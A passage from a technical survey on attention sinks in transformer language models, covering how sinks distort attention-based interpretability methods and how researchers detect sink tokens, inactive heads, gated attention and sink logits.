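where $\lambda_i$ is the row's sink share and $r_{ij}$ is the fraction of the remaining attention that goes to $j$. Within one row, the factor $1-\lambda_i$ is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect their order. It does matter when a method compares weights from different rows. In head A, S4 gives its correct parent 0.06, while S3 gives a wrong one 0.05. A method that kept every link above 0.10 would find the correct parents of S2 and S3 but lose that of S4.

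The spanning trees that Htut and colleagues extracted from BERT depend on comparing attention weights across rows, because the arrows into a word come from different rows. Suppose one row has a sink share of 0.90 and gives a word 60% of the remaining attention, for a weight of 0.06. Another row has a sink share of 0.50 and gives the same word 20% of the remaining attention, for a weight of 0.10. The second arrow has the higher weight, although the word gets a smaller share of that row's non-sink attention.

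A nearest-neighbour probe such as MechanisticProbe compares weights across texts. Suppose a useful statement always gets 60% of the attention that doesn't go to the sink, and a useless one gets 20%. In a text with a sink share of 0.50, their weights are 0.30 and 0.10. In a text with a sink share of 0.90, the useful statement has a weight of 0.06, which is much closer to 0.10 than to 0.30. A classifier that had stored the weights from the first text would misclassify this statement as useless. MechanisticProbe uses one number per layer, so other layers might correct the error, but the sink share can vary in those layers too.

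### Rows that look alike

Some methods group tokens or heads by how similar their attention is. A common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two rows divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when two rows are proportional and 0 when they have no attended token in common. For head A it gives:

| Rows compared | With the BOS column | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| S2 and S3 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
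| S3 and S4 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| S2 and S4 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

S2 and S3 have the same parent, and without BOS their rows are clearly the most alike. With BOS, all three pairs look nearly identical, and the closest pair is S3 and S4, which have different parents.

The inflation has a simple lower bound. If two rows both give the same sink a share $\lambda$, their cosine similarity is at least

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2}$$

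For $\lambda = 0.9$ this is 0.988, even if the two rows overlap only on the sink. The same arithmetic applies to two heads that process the same token, so heads with quite different functions will look nearly identical whenever both are idle.

### Low entropy without a meaningful link

Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log_2 \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the weights in a row, not on which tokens receive them, so exchanging the BOS and S2 columns wouldn't change it. A row that puts everything on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and a row spread evenly over four tokens has 2 bits. Low entropy is therefore an unreliable sign that a head is doing something specific, though researchers often use it that way. S4's row in head A has an entropy of 0.61 bits, while the active head in the averaging example, whose largest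 weight is on the correct parent, has 1.57 bits.

Li and colleagues chose heads by the average attention weight on the links of each head's own tree, which has the same weakness. If a sink is one of the possible parents, this rule favours no-op heads, which put most of their attention on the sink. Head A would score 0.80 for a tree that attaches every token to BOS, which is higher than the score of a head that put 0.60 on every correct parent.

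Hou and colleagues' use of entropy separates some of these cases. For each head of their fine-tuned GPT-2 models, they averaged the last token's attention over many number lists, once by position in the list and once by the number's rank by size, and computed the entropy of each average. A head that always attends to the first number has low entropy by position but high entropy by size, because the order of the numbers is random.

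Removing the 40% of heads with the lowest position entropy hardly changed accuracy. For the task of finding the smallest number, accuracy stayed high even with 90% removed. Removing just the 10% of heads with the lowest size entropy caused a large drop. Many of the heads that concentrated on fixed positions were therefore dispensable for this task. They may have been sink heads, but a head that always attends to the most recent number would also have low position entropy.

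### When the text has no BOS token

GPT-2's sink depends on position, and its usual input has no BOS token, so the sink falls on the first item of content. Suppose we remove BOS from the worked example and its weight moves to S1. In head A, the attention weight on S1 is then 1.00 from S2, 0.95 from S3 and 0.92 from S4, and the most-attended rule produces a star around S1.

Two of the three edges in this star are correct, so the UUAS rises from 0 to 67%, although the head's preferences among the items haven't changed. If the correct tree were a chain from S1 to S4, only one of the star's edges would be correct. So a sink on a content token can raise or lower the score, depending on the shape of the correct tree.

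A sink on S1 is harder to remove than one on BOS. Researchers can ignore the BOS column without losing an edge because BOS is not part of the correct tree. S1 is in the tree, so its column mixes the sink's weight with the weight that reflects real links.

### What this could do to MechanisticProbe

The number-list experiments with GPT-2 fit this description. Hou and colleagues don't report how much attention the first number received, so the effect of that attention on their results has to be deduced. The GPT-2 script in their code repository, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), supports the first step of this deduction, because it gives the model the 16 numbers with no BOS token and keeps the first number's attention weight.

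A sink on the first number would have little effect on attention weights averaged by rank over many lists. The number of each rank appears first in one list out of 16. If the sink share is 0.56 whatever the first number is, the sink adds $0.56/16 = 0.035$ to the average weight of every rank. In the published heat maps, which show these averages, the $k$ smallest numbers stand out in the lower layers. A sink would make this pattern fainter but couldn't create it, because it adds the same amount to every rank.

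The nearest-neighbour classifier, however, works with numbers from single lists. It represents each number by its weight in each of the twelve layers, and a sink would make these weights large for the first number, whatever its size. The closest stored cases would then be the first numbers of other lists. For $k=2$, only one in eight of those is among the two smallest in its list, so the classifier would tend to reject a first number even when it belongs in the tree. In one of the script's two test runs, the stored cases come from only 32 lists, so only about four of their first numbers would be among the two smallest.

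If the classifier missed every useful first number but made no other mistakes, its macro F1 for $k=2$ would fall only to 0.982. The published value is 0.968, so this kind of error could explain anywhere from none to a little over half of the gap to a perfect score. Comparing the result with a randomly initialized model doesn't remove the effect, because random weights give nearly even attention with no sink.

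The GPT-2 script also divides all the weights for a list by the largest of them. This could increase the differences between lists if the largest weight is the sink's own. For example, suppose that in a single layer one list has a weight of 0.30 and a sink share of 0.50, and another has a weight of 0.06 and a sink share of 0.90. Division changes the weights to 0.60 and 0.067, so a fivefold difference becomes ninefold. With twelve layers and one divisor per list, the change is smaller if every list has some layer where the sink takes nearly all the attention, because each divisor is then close to 1.

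The LLaMA experiments are less exposed to a sink on the first token. Their scripts also switch off BOS, but they skip the first token of the first statement, for reasons not given in the code. In prompts without solved examples, that token is the first in the text. Prompts with four solved examples begin with one of the examples, so the first token of the text is outside every statement the probe scores. In both cases, the sink's weight stays out of the statements' scores, but these scores still contain the factor $1-\lambda$ because the scripts never rescale them. A period inside a statement could also act as a sink and raise that statement's average.

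### Multiplying attention across layers

All of these distortions can occur within a single layer. Multiplying the attention tables of successive layers adds another, because the product moves weight towards the first token even if no head has a sink. People multiply the tables to trace indirect influence. If S4 attends to S2 in one layer, and S2 attended to S1 in the layer below, some of S1's information may have reached S4.

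The lower bound that Hou and colleagues give for the first token's share of accumulated attention has a short proof. Let $f^{(l)}_i$ be this share for token $i$ after $l$ layers, with $\epsilon$ as the least weight that any token gives the first token in any layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so its own share is always 1. For any other token, the share that is not on the first token comes only from the later tokens it attends to:

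$$1-f^{(l+1)}_i = \sum_{j \geq 2} \alpha_{ij}\,\big(1-f^{(l)}_j\big) \;\leq\; (1-\epsilon)\,\max_j \big(1-f^{(l)}_j\big)$$

The inequality holds because the weights in the sum add up to at most $1-\epsilon$. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest remaining share by at most $1-\epsilon$, and after $L$ layers

$$f^{(L)}_i \;\geq\; 1-(1-\epsilon)^L$$

The published proof compares each token only with itself in the layer below. That step can fail when a token attends mostly to other tokens, but using the maximum over all tokens instead fixes it and gives the same bound.

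With $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound takes about 32 layers to reach 0.97, but it rises much faster with a sink. The lowest BOS share in head A is 0.70. If every token put at least that share of its attention on BOS in every layer, the accumulated share would be at least 0.91 after two layers and 0.97 after three.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar result. As layers are added, accumulated attention under a causal mask converges exponentially towards the first token, regardless of what the text means. This also happens when each token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, though the rate then depends on the length of the text relative to the window. A star in the product of many attention tables is therefore not evidence of either a sink or a tree.

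#### The residual connection

The proof leaves out the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector forward from layer to layer. Attention rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, includes it by mixing each attention table $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token attends only to itself. As Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe it, the method gives the two equal weight and multiplies the results:

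$$R^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} I + \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)}, \qquad P = R^{(L)} R^{(L-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

Each row of $P$ is an estimate of how much each input token influences one token after $L$ layers. The mixing halves the weight that reaches the first token at each step, so the bound becomes $1-(1-\epsilon/2)^L$. The weight still collapses onto the first token as $L$ grows, but more slowly. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and 32 layers, the bound is 0.81 instead of 0.97.

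Nothing in a model guarantees that the mixture is equal. If attention has a weight $m$ and the residual connection $1-m$, the bound is $1-(1-m\epsilon)^L$. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate $m$ for each layer from the size of the vectors before attention ($X$), the update that attention adds ($U$), and the result ($X' = X+U$):

$$m = \frac{\|X'\| + \|U\| - \|X\|}{2\,\|X'\|}$$

If $X$ and $X'$ both have size 10 and $U$ has size 1, then $m$ is 0.05. With that value in all 32 layers and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first token's guaranteed share falls to 0.15. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the model's weights, accumulated attention collapses onto the first token as depth increases without limit if and only if the sum of $m$ over all layers is infinite. The sum is infinite for any fixed mixture.

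They then compared three kinds of rollout with each position's influence on the predicted next token, measured by the gradient, in ten models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. The error is the average distance that weight would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and data set, it was 0.62 for attention alone (ignoring the residual connection), 0.60 for equal mixing (as in the original method) and 0.09 for the measured values of $m$.

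Even the accurate version of the rollout isn't a way to recover a tree. For the five models that use ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the distance penalty. The rollout still matched the measured influence closely, with errors between 0.02 and 0.15. This match reflects position alone, because the scores no longer depended on the text.

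Influence is typically high at both ends of the prompt and low in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this shape from the architecture. The causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while the residual connection keeps a separate spike at the final token. A tree built from the final token's row of a rollout would therefore tend to favour statements near the beginning or end of the prompt, regardless of where the useful ones are.

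### When a sink does no harm

A sink outside the tree does no harm to a method that reads one head and compares weights only within a row, as long as the sink is excluded as a possible parent. In head A, the most-attended rule gets all three edges right once BOS is excluded. This works only if the remaining weights reflect a real preference, which they may not when the head's function doesn't apply.

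Comparisons between rows are also valid if every row has the same sink share. The weights on all other tokens then shrink by the same factor, which changes neither the heaviest spanning tree nor the nearest neighbours. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, though, the average sink share varied widely between layers.

Differences in sink share can be useful. BERT's direct-object head attends mostly to [SEP] from words that can't be direct objects, so a low sink share suggests that the head has found a link. A spanning tree that favours rows with low sink shares therefore gives more weight to the rows where the head's function applies. Removing all differences in sink share would discard this information.

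Finally, a punctuation mark or common word can be a hub because the model uses it. Dai and colleagues built graphs of a model's reasoning steps by circuit tracing, which estimates how much internal features contribute to the output and doesn't use attention weights as edges. Spaces, periods and the word "the" were among the nodes with the most incoming links, so they gathered information from many other nodes. When Dai and colleagues switched off the space token at layer 27 of Qwen3-0.6B, the model's output changed in 97% of cases. These hubs needn't be attention sinks, because incoming links in these graphs are not the same as attention from many tokens. But a researcher who routinely deleted every space and period from the data could remove tokens that the model relies on.

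## Finding the sink tokens and sink heads in a model

To find sinks, researchers usually measure the average attention weight that each token receives. In a text of $T$ tokens, the sink score of the token at position $k$, in layer $l$ and head $h$, is its mean weight from all later tokens:

$$s_k^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{T}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{ik}$$

In head A of the worked example, BOS gets an attention weight of 1.00 from S1, which has no other token before it, and 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 from S2, S3 and S4. The sink score is 0.85 for BOS, 0.16 for S1, 0.06 for S2 and 0.02 for S3, so any threshold between 0.16 and 0.85 selects only BOS.

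Each head needs its own score because averaging over a layer can hide a sink. If 4 of the 32 heads in a layer give a token 0.60 of their attention and the other 28 give it 0.01, the layer average is only 0.08.

Published versions of the formula differ slightly. Gu and colleagues include the weight that a token gives itself, which for the first token is always 1 under a causal mask. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides by $T$ for every position. This makes little difference for the first token, but it hides sinks further into the text. For example, if a token three quarters of the way through a long text gets a weight of 0.40 from every later token, it scores 0.40 with the formula above but only 0.10 when the sum is divided by $T$.

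Scores near the end of a text are unreliable because they average very few rows. The first few rows can also mislead, since a token with only two or three predecessors can attend to few positions. Yang and Song (2026) leave out the first 16 rows for this reason in *Before Attention Sinks Form*.

### Choosing a threshold

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink on the first token if the score is above 0.3. They say there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and they chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict but not too sensitive to text length. The proportion of heads that pass falls as texts get longer, and falls faster with a stricter threshold, so they compare models only at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. With a threshold of 0.3 and 64 tokens, 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% in Llama 3 8B have a first-token sink.

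A threshold of 0.3 can be too high for extracting a tree. If the correct parent gets 30% of the attention that doesn't go to the sink, a sink with more than 0.23 of the total attention outweighs the parent, and the edge goes to the sink instead. It is safer to repeat the extraction with several thresholds and see whether the tree changes.

Su and colleagues describe a relative rule under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than $\tau$ times the average total. Every row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the average total is always 1. With their example value of $\tau = 1000$, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can qualify.

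Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't require a guess about which token is the sink. Let $c_j$ be the average of column $j$ over all $T$ rows. The concentration of the columns is

$$C = 1 + \frac{1}{\log T}\sum_j c_j \log c_j$$

Concentration is 0 when every column gets the same attention and 1 when a single column gets all of it. Head A has a concentration of 0.73. A head with high concentration but a low score for BOS must have its sink elsewhere, and researchers found one such head in Pythia 410M.

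Sinks also vary with depth. In most of the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested, attention is spread widely in the first layers, concentrates on BOS in the middle layers and becomes more local near the end. They report that the layer where the sink appears is fixed for each model. Yang and Song found an exception in Qwen3. The first layer where at least half the heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40 others. Researchers who want to avoid sinks by reading only certain layers should therefore check those layers on the texts they plan to analyse.

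### Which tokens to check

The usual candidates for sink tokens are the special tokens at the start of the text, the first content token if there is no BOS token, chat-template tokens (which mark where each speaker's turn begins), separators, punctuation, line breaks and very common words such as "and".

The sink's position can differ even between models of the same family. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) plotted the attention of several models on the same exam question. Qwen2.5-14B used the first token as its sink, but Qwen2.5-7B tended to use the second. Llama 2 7B and OLMo-2 7B each had two sinks, and the later one was at a different position in each model.

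A token can have a high sink score because of its meaning. For example, if the correct tree is a star, its root should get attention from every other item. Random text is a useful control. When Gu and colleagues replaced natural text with random tokens, the proportion of heads with a first-token sink fell only from 99% to 91% in Llama 3 8B, and from 97% to 75% in Mistral 7B. Most of these sinks therefore don't depend on what the text means.

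When the sink may be a content token, as with S1 in the example without BOS, researchers can shuffle the items. Attention that reflects a real preference for S1 should follow it to its new position, while attention to a positional sink stays on whichever item comes first.

### Secondary sinks in reasoning traces

In some models, checking only the start of the text misses some sinks. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, distinguish primary sinks, which appear in the same early layer as the BOS sink and last as long, from secondary sinks. A secondary sink behaves like an ordinary token at first and becomes a sink only in the middle layers. It can appear at any position in the text.

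Wong and colleagues had three reasoning models write out solutions to competition mathematics problems, and looked for tokens with high attention weights. The hidden states of these sinks (their vectors in the residual stream) were at least ten times longer than average and pointed in nearly the same direction as that of BOS. This led to a faster test, which counts token $t$ as a sink in a layer if

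$$\frac{x_t \cdot x_{\text{BOS}}}{\|x_t\|\,\|x_{\text{BOS}}\|} > 0.95$$

The test needs one comparison per token in each layer, while an attention table for a 10,000-token trace has about 50 million unmasked weights per head.

In DeepSeek-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning traces, BOS and two chat-template tokens were primary sinks. The tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 looked normal until layer 22, where they became secondary sinks. From that layer on, they resembled BOS: their hidden states had very large norms, but their keys and values had small ones.

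The change happens in layer 22's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately after attention. For 75 such tokens, the input to this network had little similarity to the BOS direction, but the output was almost fully aligned with it. Earlier layers seem to select the tokens, since by layer 19 future sinks already formed a cluster separate from other uninformative tokens. Replacing a future sink's activations in one of these earlier layers with those of an average token often kept it from becoming a sink, and this worked better the later the layer was.

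Secondary sinks draw less attention than BOS and last for 2 to 22 layers, the upper end being about half the model's layers. Those whose feed-forward output vector has a larger norm are stronger and last longer. Attention on BOS is weakest in the middle layers, just as the secondary sinks appear, so they may partly replace it.

Wong and colleagues then gave the traces from DeepSeek-14B to models from 11 families. The table shows results for 30 traces.

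| Model | Secondary sinks | Layers where most appear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 | 14–19 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 75 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 134 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33,727 | 7–9 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 68,709 | 12–14 |

Secondary sinks appeared in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, but not in the smallest Qwen3 models or in the Llama 3.1, CodeLlama and Mathstral families. Microsoft's phi-4 is an unclear case because the test detected exactly one extra sink per trace, always at layer 4, which suggests a fixed token in the prompt rather than one that depends on the reasoning.

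Training on mathematics seems to affect the number of secondary sinks, given the difference between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-Math-7B, and Wong and colleagues suggest that these sinks support reasoning. But DeepSeek-14B had slightly fewer than Qwen2.5-14B, the model it was built on (75 against 87), so further training on reasoning doesn't always add more. The effect of secondary sinks on the text a model generates is still unknown.

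Many secondary sinks are spaces, line breaks or commas, but some are digits. In Qwen3-14B, the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9 made up about 32% of secondary sinks. Wong and colleagues describe these tokens as uninformative, but a digit in a mathematical solution may be part of a statement that a researcher wants to place in the tree.

Deleting only the first token can therefore leave sinks inside the text being analysed. These could distort the results of methods such as the one in *Thought Anchors*, which ranks sentences by the attention they receive from later ones. In a 10,000-token trace, the average weight in a late row is about 0.0001. A secondary sink with a weight of 0.10 in a 20-token sentence raises that sentence's average by 0.005, which is fifty times the row average.

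The cosine test finds only tokens whose hidden states resemble that of BOS, so it would miss any sink that works differently. It also assumes BOS is a sink in the layer being tested. Also using the sink score covers both cases.

### Testing whether a head is inactive

A sink head puts much of its attention on a sink, but it isn't necessarily inactive. In the averaging example, each idle head gave BOS 0.90 of S4's attention. Head A gives BOS the same share, even though its remaining weights favour the correct parent.

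Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared six measures of inactivity, applying each one to every head separately. Here $H_i$ is the entropy of row $i$, $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$, and $o_i$ is the head's output for that token.

| Measure | Formula | Sign of inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| First-token weight | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \alpha_{i1}$ | high |
| Average row entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i H_i$ | low |
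| First-token value norm | $\lVert v_1\rVert$ | low |
| Average value norm | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert$ | low |
| Last-token output norm | $\lVert o_T\rVert$ | low |
| Average output norm | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \lVert o_i\rVert$ | low |

They also tested a version of each measure that divides a head's score by the average for its layer, because typical values differ greatly between layers. With a threshold of 0.1, a head counts as inactive if its output norm is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

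The measures select quite different heads. The researchers set each threshold to select about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Apart from the two versions of first-token weight, every measure shared fewer than 19% of its selected heads with first-token weight.

To test which heads were inactive, they set the outputs of heads selected separately for each question to zero while 14 models answered multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average percentage of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

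| Benchmark | First-token weight | Best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 6.9% | 14.5% |

The last column somewhat overstates how well the other measures perform, because it uses whichever of them worked best for each model. Still, a single measure, the average output norm relative to the layer, was the best for 8 of the 14 models on MMLU. First-token weight was best for three.

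First-token weight failed most clearly on OLMo-2. In the instruction-tuned version, it identified only 1.5% of heads as removable on MMLU, compared with 19.5% for the relative output norm. One likely reason is that OLMo-2 has a second sink, which first-token weight doesn't measure. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sink is usually the second token. On PIQA, first-token weight identified none of that model's heads as removable, while the first-token value norm identified 28.7%.

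Thresholds for first-token weight also transfer badly between data sets. Selecting 15% of the heads in the same OLMo-2 model required a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.265 on PIQA and 0.109 on WinoGrande. The thresholds for the relative output norm varied less, at 0.457, 0.435 and 0.473. The heads selected by first-token weight were mostly in later layers on MMLU but often in early layers on PIQA, so a list of inactive heads from one data set may be wrong for another.

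The output norm works better because it combines the weights with the values, so it also detects a head that produces a near-zero output by attending to several tokens with small value vectors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the output before multiplying by $W_O$, but including $W_O$ gave similar results in the three models they checked.

The average over a whole text may still be too coarse for tree extraction. A head like Gemma's apostrophe head is idle in most rows and does something specific in a few, so its average output could be small even though those few rows contain a real link. Keeping $\lVert o_i\rVert$ for each row would preserve the difference between idle and active rows. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a limited test, since a head may track grammar without affecting the choice of answer.

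### Removing heads that attend to BOS

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, viewed first-token weight more favourably. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a high BOS score hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, while removing one with a low score sometimes lowered it. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in deeper layers. Llama also had some in early layers, where removing a head occasionally reduced accuracy.

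They then removed many heads at once, starting with those that had the highest BOS scores. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 in Qwen3-4B. Choosing heads by BOS score preserved accuracy better than choosing them by the size of their weights or by a combination of weights and activations.

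The two studies are compatible. Sok and colleagues didn't compare BOS scores with output norms and didn't test OLMo-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could safely remove only 8.6% of heads by first-token weight, and Sok and colleagues saw MMLU accuracy drop from 0.653 to 0.524 at a pruning ratio of 25%.

Removing these heads did much more damage when models had to write out their reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the results at a ratio of 12.5% were:

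| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.392 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.715 | 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.861 | 0.317 |

This is a strong reason not to discard every BOS sink head before extracting a reasoning tree, especially in Qwen3-4B. It doesn't prove that any particular head carries out a reasoning step, because small errors can accumulate over a long solution.

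BOS scores also fall as the text gets longer, although the heads with the highest scores lose the least. A fixed threshold will therefore select fewer heads in a long reasoning trace than in a short question.

### Models with a gate

In a model with gated attention, a head can be idle without a sink. The most effective gate that Qiu and colleagues tested multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. In the simplest version, each head has a single number $g_i$ for token $i$, and token $j$ contributes

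$$g_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j W_O$$

The rows of the attention table still sum to 1, but the column of high weights on the first token largely disappears.

These tables look cleaner, but they can be harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives S2 a weight of 0.80 and its gate is 0.02. The table shows a strong link to S2, but the effective weight is only 0.016. Researchers therefore need to save the gate values $g_i$ along with the weights, because a low gate value is now the sign that a head might be idle, as a high weight on BOS is in an ordinary model. Low gate values are common, and the average was 0.17 for the version with one number per head.

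Some gates don't remove the sink. The first token still got 30% of attention when all heads shared the same gate, and 36% when the gate didn't depend on the input. When the gate could not go below 0.5, the first token got 45%, close to the 47% it got without a gate.

### Models with a sink logit

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give each head a learned number $b$, the sink logit, which competes with the scores of the real tokens. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a fixed constant to the softmax denominator. If $z_{ij}$ is the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, the weights in gpt-oss are

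$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{z_{il}}}$$

The term $e^b$ takes a share of the attention but has no value vector. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards this share without rescaling the rest, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. The missing part, $1-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}$, is the share assigned to the sink logit $b$.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as applying a gate to ordinary softmax weights. Let $Z_i = \sum_l e^{z_{il}}$. Multiplying and dividing by $Z_i$ gives

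$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{Z_i}{e^b + Z_i}\cdot\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{Z_i}$$

The second fraction is the ordinary softmax weight. The first is the same for every token in the row, so it affects only methods that compare rows, as the factor $1-\lambda_i$ does in an ordinary model.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that when a first-token sink has a near-zero value, the head's output is approximately $1-\lambda_i$ times what it would be if the other weights were rescaled to sum to 1, where $\lambda_i$ is the sink's attention weight. If a sink logit replaced BOS in head A and took the same share of attention, S4's row would contain 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02, and the missing 0.90 would have gone to the logit.

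The logit doesn't always replace the first-token sink, as the tests in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* also showed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found BOS sinks in gpt-oss, particularly in the middle layers. They suggest that these sinks remain because the logit has no value vector and so can't add a constant update to the output. A researcher therefore has to measure both the attention missing from each row and the sink scores of the real tokens.

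In gpt-oss, the BOS sink also rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because layers that attend to the whole text alternate with layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. A token outside the window can't receive attention, so the sink score in those layers should average only the rows whose window includes the token.

Sok and colleagues warn that in models with a gate or a sink logit, their BOS score could be low for every head and no longer rank them. The output norm is still usable if researchers measure it after the gate or after removing the logit's share of the attention.

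## Telling an idle head from one that passes information through a sink

Deleting a sink's column is safe only if the column contains no real links. Suppose the text of the worked example has a period after S2, and S4 places 0.90 of its attention on that period, 0.05 on S3, 0.03 on S2 and 0.02 on S1. If the period's value vector is close to zero, the head is idle in this row. But an earlier layer may have copied the content of S2 to the period. In that case, the 0.90 weight links S4 to its correct parent, S2, and deleting the period's column makes S3 the parent instead.

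An idle head and one that passes information through a sink can't be told apart by their attention weights, which are identical. Researchers therefore have to examine the value vectors and the head's output before filtering, because filtering removes the sink's weight from the table.

### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, describe two mechanisms that produce the same column of high weights. In no-op attention, the sink's value vector is close to zero. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length and adds a shared update to every token that attends to it. If token $i$ puts nearly all its weight on sink $s$, the head adds approximately

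$$u_i \approx \alpha_{is}\, v_s W_O$$

They designed a small task for each mechanism. In the no-op task, a single attention head receives 32 random vectors. It must output zero for any vector that has a positive dot product with a fixed direction and reproduce the others, so a head that is always off can't solve the task. In training, the head learned to direct attention from the vectors with a positive dot product to a sink whose own value was close to zero.

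A variant of the task supplied a dedicated first token to serve as the sink. Tokens that needed no update gave it 99.3% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.2%. Its transformed value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. Fesser and colleagues then intervened on the trained model:

| Change to the sink | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 |
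| Give it an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Remove it and renormalize the other weights | 0.144 |

Once the sink had an ordinary value, the high attention weights on it transmitted a large update. Removing the sink also did damage, because tokens that needed no update then received a mixture of ordinary values.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find the token that points furthest along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every token. The position of this source token varies between sequences. In this task, the sink's value vector was about as long as those of other tokens, and all tokens received nearly the same update.

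### Measuring the value and the update

The two tasks suggest two measurements. The first is the length of the sink's value vector divided by the average length for the other tokens in the same head. When counting sinks, Fesser and colleagues treat a ratio of at most 0.2 as a sign of a no-op and one of at least 0.5 as a sign of a broadcast, and leave ratios in between unclassified.

The other measurement is the stable rank of the head's update. If $U$ is the matrix whose rows are the updates $u_i$, its stable rank is

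$$\text{sr}(U) = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries divided by the largest part of that sum that a single direction can account for. It is 1 if three tokens receive the same vector, and 3 if they receive perpendicular vectors of equal length. A broadcast sink should give a value close to 1.

Head A shows why the stable rank isn't enough by itself. Suppose the transformed value vectors of S1, S2 and S3 have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The BOS vector is either zero or has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other three.

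| Length of BOS's value | Update to S2 | Update to S3 | Update to S4 | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The stable rank is close to 1 in both cases. When BOS is empty, most of what remains is the value of S1, the correct parent of both S2 and S3. A low stable rank can therefore come from correct edges that share a parent, so it helps confirm a broadcast only after the value ratio has ruled out an empty sink.

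### How small the sink's value must be

A head could also output almost nothing because several value vectors cancel each other. Fesser and colleagues prove that this is hardly possible when the attention is concentrated enough. Their Lemma 1 considers a group of tokens that all attend to sink $s$ and uses three quantities:

- $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of attention that any token in the group gives to tokens other than the sink.
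- $\delta$ is the greatest length of the head's output for any token in the group.
- $V$ is the length of the longest value vector in the text.

If the values and the output are in the same space (for example, both after multiplication by $W_O$), then

$$\|v_s\| \leq \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

To prove this, we split the output for token $i$ into the sink's part, $\alpha_{is} v_s$, and the rest. The rest has length at most $\varepsilon V$, because the other weights sum to at most $\varepsilon$. The sink's part is the output minus the rest, so its length is at most $\delta + \varepsilon V$. Since $\alpha_{is}$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$, dividing by $1-\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

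For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $V = 1$, the bound is $0.15/0.9$, or about 0.17. If a head puts 90% of its attention on a sink and outputs almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be at most about a sixth as long as the longest value vector.

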